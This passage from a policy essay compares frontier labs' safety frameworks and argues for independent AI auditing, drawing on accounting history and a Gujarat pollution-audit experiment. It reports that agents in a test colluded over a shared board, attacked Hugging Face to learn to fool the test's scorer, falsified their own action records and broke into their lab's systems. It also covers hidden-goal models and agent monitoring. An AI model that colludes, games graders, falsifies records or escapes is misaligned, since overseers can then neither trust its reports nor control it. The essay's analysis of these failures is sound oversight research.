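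| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body | For the policy in general, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive |
| If a rival goes ahead | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions | Google DeepMind may not follow its own protocols unless others adopt similar ones | Anthropic keeps its own plans, but follows its stricter industry-wide recommendations only if others do |

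The empty cells in Anthropic's column are surprising because its chief executive uses the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview as his main argument for binding rules. Anthropic's four thresholds cover known and new chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. Its previous policy listed cyber operations as a danger to investigate but set no threshold for them. California's SB 53 covers some cyberattacks, so Anthropic has to address those in the separate document it wrote for that law.

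OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all take cyberattacks seriously, but a reader couldn't predict from their frameworks that they would treat the same model alike. If a model could break into ordinary company networks on its own, but only with known methods, OpenAI would rate it High and require three kinds of safeguard. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much harm the model adds, which depends on how many attackers don't already have that ability. The model's hacking ability wouldn't reach any of Anthropic's thresholds, although the company could still decide to restrict it.

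### What happened when the rules applied

The labs have also disagreed with outsiders about what their own rules require. Most of the known cases come from Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The article is based on the work of the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to these policies and is critical of the labs.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and acknowledged that its protections against misalignment might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those protections only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. Autonomy appears in the framework's description of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards. That gives OpenAI's reading some support, though the critics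 who called the list clear seem to have the stronger argument.

In the same month, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson said that the Gemini 3 Pro evaluations still applied, and later said that Google had done additional ones.

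xAI had the clearest rule, which barred any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. It argued that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

These cases are not a random sample, because the Midas Project looks for violations. But they show that even a precise number does little to constrain a lab if the lab decides which models the number applies to.

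OpenAI's handling of Astra is harder to judge. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of models intended for release and a longer hold on the largest planned run. Many Astra workloads stopped, but those that met new security requirements continued.

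OpenAI could reasonably say that it had specified the safeguards and that its promise to halt had therefore lapsed. A critic could reply that OpenAI wrote the new requirements when it already had the model, and judged for itself whether they were good enough. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but in mid-August it was still planning the revision.

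A lab can also be stricter than its written framework requires. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Meta's delay of Muse was also voluntary. Comparing frameworks could therefore miss some convergence in what the labs do, though they have not promised outsiders that it will last.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

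The clearest weakening of a lab's standards is in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could deploy a model that had crossed the next danger level only after putting the required safeguards in place. The company had also pledged to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough, but version 3.0 dropped that pledge.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If it paused while less careful labs carried on, those labs would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on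 its own.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher reports him saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. This is a weakness of firm thresholds. The greater the burden on a lab that crosses one, the more the lab gains from a test result just below it. Removing the burden makes honest measurement easier, but it also removes much of the reason to measure.

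The new version is weaker in only some respects. Anthropic now publishes risk reports that weigh a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards together, and it aims to have outsiders review them. Its public safety goals are also more ambitious, but it calls them goals rather than "hard commitments". An auditor could have checked whether the safeguards in the old policy were in place, but much of the work under the new one would be judging whether Anthropic's reasoning is convincing.

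Anthropic now recommends stronger protection against insiders than it has firmly committed to provide. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered any sophisticated insider. Its 2026 policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, every lab guard against malicious employees with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. This is far stricter than the 2025 standard, but Anthropic hasn't promised to meet it unconditionally.

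### Clauses that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

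Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 80%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards to 81% if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change, and other labs with the same clause could do the same. None of them could go below 80%, so the clause can't start a race to the bottom, but it lets the least careful serious competitor determine the minimum for the others.

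Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments". The conditions in the special clause, including the public announcement, don't apply to that step. Meta's framework, as METR quotes it, bases danger levels on what a model would "uniquely enable". If a rival has already released a model with the same ability, Meta could argue that its own enables nothing unique. OpenAI avoids this problem for biological weapons by measuring a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release can't change the baseline.

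OpenAI's clause could lead it to weaken its safeguards if a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's could lead it to strengthen its own if rivals are careful. Anthropic has committed to following its stricter industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Google DeepMind's wording could have either effect.

These clauses give reason to doubt that competition will make the labs' own frameworks stricter, but they help the case for a common standard. If an outside body could show that every leading lab met a strict rule, OpenAI would have no excuse to lower its safeguards, and Anthropic would have promised to match those of the other labs.

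### What makes the frameworks alike

Labs openly copy each other. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that it drew partly on Meta's framework in setting its criteria for which dangers to track. Copying spreads convenient ideas as quickly as good ones. Just before California's law took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with it, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than Anthropic's main policy. OpenAI later wrote one too. It may not have copied the idea, since both companies faced the same penalties, but the change made the two labs more alike and neither of them safer.

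People also carry ideas between labs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and safety researchers still change employers, which probably helps explain the shared vocabulary. These moves are a weaker reason to expect better rules, because researchers can share their opinions about what works with a new employer but usually can't share confidential evidence.

Law has a more visible effect on the text of the standards. SB 53 lists ten topics, so every large lab now writes about all ten. The EU's code of practice also requires measurable danger levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, so a lab whose model reaches its highest level has to define another. Law can also lead a lab to put back a danger it had removed. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. A year later, OpenAI included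 harmful manipulation in the framework it wrote for regulators, most likely because the EU code names it. That was a small step towards safety, but the law still lets the lab decide how much manipulation is too much.

Shared evaluators could improve the labs' rules as well as make them more alike, because their tests can reveal flaws. Early in 2026, according to METR, a member of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR is now also assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If monitoring fails in the same way at both labs, each has a reason to fix it regardless of what the other has published. But if every lab relies on the same few evaluators, every framework may also inherit those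 evaluators' favourite tests and blind spots. In the step-by-step account of audits at Alder, Birch and Cedar, both a good rule and a bad one spread this way.

Accidents may have done more than any of these causes to make the labs' standards alike. Since its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI has monitored every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools. Anthropic's plan for automated research includes keeping logs of all critical development work and having AI search them for trouble. The two labs are moving towards a similar safeguard, although Anthropic's is a goal tied to a future threshold. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. A lab is unlikely to use that much computing power just to resemble its competitors, so this similarity is better evidence of progress on safety than a shared heading is.

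The labs also increasingly rely on written arguments for safety. Google DeepMind requires one before the general release of a model that has reached a danger level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should come before any further frontier reinforcement learning, ideally in the form of a "safety case", the evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" at every threshold. It prefers this to fixed requirements because nobody can yet specify the right tests and safeguards in detail.

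Written arguments let each lab explain its reasoning for a new kind of model, but two labs could submit documents with the same structure but very different standards of proof. Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, with standards bodies and auditors doing so voluntarily in the meantime.

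## Whether auditors can learn what works and stay independent

Third parties who judge the labs' safety arguments need to be able to recognise a bad argument and be willing to report it. American financial accounting is a good place to look for evidence that they can do both, because it began much as Dean Ball wants AI auditing to begin, with auditors checking companies against rules the companies had chosen themselves.

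### How American accounting got its standards

Before the 1930s, an American company could largely decide how to calculate its own profit. Suppose a shop buys a lamp for $10 and later an identical one for $14, then sells one of them for $20. Its profit is $10 if it counts the older lamp as sold and $6 if it counts the newer one. Both answers are valid, but an investor comparing two shops needs to know which method each used.

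In 1932, after the stock market crash, a committee of the accountants' professional institute proposed to the New York Stock Exchange that each company go on choosing its accounting methods within broad limits, as long as it disclosed them and used them consistently. An auditor would check that it did. The committee's chairman, George O. May of the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, thought a detailed common rulebook was impractical. Ball's plan for the labs' frameworks is very similar to the committee's proposal.

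Laws of 1933 and 1934 required audits of companies that sold shares to the public, and gave a new federal agency, the SEC, the power to write accounting rules. The SEC mostly left this to the accountants, who knew that it could still decide to write the rules itself. From the late 1930s, a committee mostly of practising accountants published 51 bulletins over two decades. Auditors' experience was most useful at this stage. The members had seen many companies deal with the same problem, so they knew which methods were workable and which misled investors. They ruled out some bad methods but often allowed several others, and American companies can still use either method for the lamps.

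Practising auditors had more trouble with rules that their clients disliked. In 1962 the committee's successor, the Accounting Principles Board, told companies to spread the benefit of a new tax credit over several years. Some of the largest accounting firms wouldn't hold their clients to the rule, the SEC accepted both methods, and the board dropped the requirement in 1964. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) replaced the board in 1973. Its seven members worked full-time and had to leave their firms.

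Some changes came only after a scandal, even though accountants already knew what to do. In 1938 it emerged that executives at the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets. The auditors hadn't checked the warehouses for the goods or written to the customers who supposedly owed money, because ordinary practice didn't require it. Some auditors already did both, and in 1939 the institute made them normal procedure.

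FASB had to wait much longer for one of its rules. By 1993 it had concluded that companies should count employee stock options as a cost. Companies protested, the Senate passed a resolution against the plan 88 to 9, and FASB settled for disclosure in the notes to the accounts. It made the rule compulsory in 2004, after the collapse of the energy company Enron and other scandals had weakened the opposition.

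Enron also showed that accounting rules aren't enough if the auditor depends on the client. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. At the time, the big accounting firms reviewed each other's work, and Andersen published a favourable review by its rival Deloitte weeks after Enron's bankruptcy. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit overseen by the SEC. The board decides who may audit public companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. Public companies fund it through a compulsory fee.

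So auditors' experience supplied most of the candidate rules, but only law or scandal made audits compulsory, imposed rules that clients disliked and put someone independent in charge of the auditors. These changes took 70 years from May's letter.

AI auditors will probably find it harder to learn from experience than accountants did. Accountants could compare companies' published accounts, but much of the evidence about a lab's safeguards is secret. Accounting rules are also partly conventions. If every shop assumes it sells its oldest stock first, investors can compare shops, even if another method would have worked just as well. But a rule about testing or monitoring doesn't help unless it prevents harm, even if every lab adopts it.

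### How slowly disasters teach

To find out whether a safety rule prevents harm, somebody has to compare results under different rules. Suppose, using invented rates, that a lab has a 2% chance of a disaster each year under one practice and a 1% chance under another. The second practice would halve the risk, so it would be well worth finding.

When a researcher compares the two practices, luck can make one look better even if they are equally safe. At the usual 5% significance level, this happens in one out of 20 such comparisons. Luck can also hide a real difference. With 80% power, another common choice, the researcher detects a difference of the assumed size four times out of five.

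The number of lab-years needed under each practice (one lab following it for one year is one lab-year) is then roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the yearly chances of disaster. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The square brackets measure how much the results vary by luck, and the bottom of the fraction measures how far apart the two practices are. For disasters this gives:

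7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

If five labs followed each practice, the comparison would take about 460 years, and the labs would have almost 70 disasters in that time.

Near misses are incidents that could have led to a disaster but didn't, such as an agent that escapes from a test and is caught before it does damage. They are more common than disasters, so auditors can learn from them faster. Suppose each year a lab has a 50% chance of at least one near miss under the first practice and 25% under the second. The same formula then gives about 55 lab-years. If near misses are common enough to count individually, and labs average 10 a year under the first practice and 5 under the second, the variance of each count is roughly equal to its average. The calculation becomes 7.85 × (10 + 5) / (10 − 5)², or about five lab-years.

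| What the researcher counts | First practice | Second practice | Lab-years needed under each | Time with five labs following each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters | 2% a year | 1% a year | about 2,300 | about 460 years |
| Years with at least one near miss | 50% | 25% | about 55 | 11 years |
| Individual near misses | 10 a year | 5 a year | about 5 | 1 year |

The last row is the most hopeful but also the least reliable. It assumes that near misses happen independently, but one flaw in a lab's computers may cause several at once. It also assumes that the practice that prevents near misses prevents disasters too, which is plausible for escapes from a test environment but less plausible for a model that has learned to misbehave only when nobody can catch it.

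No auditor with two or three clients could collect this much evidence alone. It would have to come from all the labs, through shared reports of near misses.

In 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner heading to an airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of near misses from pilots of every airline. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

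METR has started doing this for AI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed non-public information. METR now wants labs to log such incidents systematically, and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

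A list of 44 incidents doesn't give an incident rate unless each lab also reports how much work its agents did. Labs with poor monitoring also notice fewer incidents, so somebody has to test each lab's monitoring, for instance by staging harmless incidents and counting how many the lab catches.

California's duty to report covers only critical safety incidents, so many near misses fall outside it. A lab that voluntarily reports one risks bad publicity and gives plaintiffs evidence to use in court. Some protection like that given to pilots would help, although it shouldn't cover recklessness.

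### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Shared reports are of little use if the auditors who check them distort their findings to keep clients. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the Gujarat state pollution regulator.

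Gujarat already required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor each year. An audit team had to meet technical standards and renew its certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. A plant could reportedly buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

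The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose half of the plants in each region for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements without warning.
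4. From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Repeated measurements at plants under the old system showed that auditors had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit in 29% of cases. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new system, such false reports fell by 80%, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement wasn't due to better auditors.

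The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ), mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment or the common pool would have achieved alone. There is weaker evidence that paying for accuracy made a further difference in the second year. The researchers caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

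The finding about incentives probably carries over to AI. Rules on qualifications and rotation did little in Gujarat while the plants paid the auditors and nobody checked the readings. This supports the worry that labs will pick a lenient certifier, and suggests that licences alone won't prevent this.

The repeated measurements are much harder to copy in AI audits. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and a second team could take the same reading a couple of weeks later. The auditors knew how to measure pollution but often had a financial reason not to. Even an honest AI auditor may not know whether a model is hiding something, and a second auditor may not know either.

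One way around this is to plant a flaw and see whether the auditor finds it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers did something similar when they trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could only use the model as a customer would and couldn't see its weights or training data. Such trials test an auditor's skill as well as honesty, but only for flaws that somebody has thought to plant.

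Frontier AI also has far fewer companies to audit than the 473 plants in Gujarat, but a regulator could assign auditors at random to individual model releases. If honest and dishonest reports were as common as in Gujarat, the regulator would need about 39 audits under each payment system, by the formula above. Five labs that each release four models a year would supply enough audits for both systems in about four years. The regulator could learn which way of paying auditors works long before anyone learns which safety practices prevent disasters.

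### Small evaluators and powerful clients

Most AI auditors in 2026 are small nonprofits. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC (2026). It announced in August that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year.

Large firms are also entering the business. Anthropic has brought in staff from Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards, and is paying for the work itself. It said the work was urgent, but that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. It also said there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

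Donations can free an evaluator from depending on the labs for money, but not for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's legislature, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). An evaluator that a lab shuts out loses much of its usefulness, even if the lab never paid it. A common pool like Gujarat's would therefore solve only the funding problem.

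Assessors' personal interests can also compromise their independence. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors who come from a lab may still own shares in it, and that others may hope for a job there later.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking labs to give several outside groups full editorial control and as much access as the labs' own safety staff have. With several evaluators inside, a lab would gain less by excluding one. A law that guaranteed access would help more, but Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to bring about deeper changes.

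*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best of current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly judge particular systems. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole. Level 1 is meant as the baseline for frontier AI, and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

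The levels would make it harder for a lab to present a short visit as a full inspection. But they measure how much an auditor knows about a lab, not how much anyone knows about safety. A level 4 audit could prove that Cedar gives testers five days without showing whether five days is enough.

The paper's many contributors include Ball and people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical problems first-hand, and their organisations would probably get some of the auditing work. The paper recommends safeguards against conflicts of interest, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors. A strict waiting period would be hard to apply now, since few people outside the labs have the necessary skills.

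### What METR learned at OpenAI, and on whose terms

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed picture of such work so far. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated the July attack on Hugging Face during six days at OpenAI's offices.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board the agents had set up. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of them had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

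Other labs can use these findings without learning any of OpenAI's secrets. They can check whether agents in separate tests share a tool they could use to communicate, and whether every task in a test has a solution. Their auditors now have a reason to check that an agent's records are genuine.

The investigation helps them much less in choosing a remedy, because it didn't cover the training behind the behaviour or the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. METR had earlier argued that investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder. At OpenAI, the investigators couldn't use the main model, which the company had switched off and encrypted.

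OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The original plan allowed two days. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they said this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 records from a broader search.

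Without the extra data it got after the first two days, METR would have had a much poorer account of the incident, and OpenAI had no obligation to let it return. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team's view had "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that it learned only on the last day about the complex way the agents had organised themselves (The Indian Express, *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*).

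METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000, because there was far too much material for three people to read. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. An auditor that relies on a lab's model to analyse the lab's agents may inherit the model's blind spots, even if it pays for access.

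OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

The investigators wrote in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. There is no sign that they hid anything important, and a less honest auditor would have left the footnote out. But the pressure Bauer-Kahan described clearly affected an evaluator that took no fee.

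Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems matters more for judging how serious the incident was. OpenAI said the collaboration had set an important precedent and that it would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. Both can be right, because outsiders learned far more than they usually do, but the company that had the accident decided which questions they could ask.

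### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

An outside investigator also depends on employees who can explain what the data means. METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

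Korbak wrote that he was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, and that OpenAI told him orally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

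OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement published in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI gave no details, saying a public back-and-forth would not be productive. Without them, outsiders can't tell who is right.

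Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but in November it named METR among its four outside assessors. They also warned that colleagues had become afraid to speak to outsiders, which is harder to check. If they are right, auditors will learn less at OpenAI whether or not the dismissals were justified, because an employee who doesn't know which conversation might get him fired will probably say as little as possible.

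A lab has a legitimate interest in keeping its secrets, but an auditor needs to hear some of them to do the work. A written agreement could list what employees may tell the auditor and name someone outside their line of management to settle doubtful cases. It would also protect the lab from real leaks, since no one could claim to have misunderstood the rules.

### Carrying lessons from one lab to the next

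Confidentiality between clients is an old problem in accounting. A large accounting firm may audit two competitors, with separate teams that don't discuss their clients. But when one team discovers a new kind of fraud, the firm can add a check for it to the manual that all its teams use, without naming the client.

AI evaluators can do the same with findings like METR's, but it is harder with evidence that one lab's safeguard works better than another's. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects auditors who work with several companies to spot patterns and spread good practice. It also suggests letting only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, at the lab and under a strict secrecy agreement. That would reassure the labs, but fewer people would be able to compare their safeguards.

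A permanent board could collect the lessons instead. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that writing fixed audit standards for AI is harmful because it adds to a growing number of inconsistent standards that soon go out of date. A standard written for the first version of ChatGPT, they say, would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023, after OpenAI had changed the underlying model and added images. They propose an AI Audit Standards Board that would keep updating the methods and would examine a company's safety culture as well as how it develops its models. People whom AI might harm would have a say alongside the developers.

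Manheim and colleagues cite FASB as a model. FASB decides how companies must present their accounts, while the PCAOB sets the rules for audits, and frontier AI has no equivalent of either. A board for audit methods could require that auditors see all of an agent's records from a given period instead of a selection. It wouldn't set a limit on how often an agent may escape, so it wouldn't answer the objection that auditing a lab against its own rules is circular. But audit methods are probably the easier place to start, because people can agree on them without first agreeing on how much risk to accept.

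A second proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* resembles the PCAOB more closely. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would write standards that take effect once the government approves them, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. SAFA, the planned industry body, would also certify auditors, but it would answer to the companies they audit. The accounting profession supervised itself until 2002, and Andersen's favourable review shows that this supervision was unreliable.

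To pool lessons, a board would need every lab to report near misses in a common format, along with how much its agents had run. When a flaw was urgent, the board could warn all the labs within days without saying where it had occurred. Comparisons between practices would take longer, and removing the labs' names would hide little when there are only five or six of them. The board could publish its conclusions after a year's delay and keep the underlying figures private, though outsiders would then have to trust its analysis.

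The board would also need legal authority, since an auditor who has signed a secrecy agreement can't send the board evidence without the lab's consent. Funding would be a smaller problem. If five labs each had annual revenue of $20 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year, more than the commitments METR announced in August. The levy could pay auditors whom the board assigned at random, and other teams to repeat a fifth of the auditors' work, as in Gujarat.

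People with the right skills would be much scarcer than money. The board would compete for them with the labs and with the evaluators it was supposed to supervise, and hiring experts from METR would leave METR with fewer. The board would also face political pressure. FASB had full-time members and a respected procedure, but it still gave way on stock options when the Senate objected.

A board could probably find out within a few years which audit methods miss planted flaws and which labs fail to notice staged incidents. It would need much longer to learn whether 30 days of testing prevent more disasters than five days. Until then, it would have to put off standardizing the length of testing across labs, or pay some labs to keep testing for longer.
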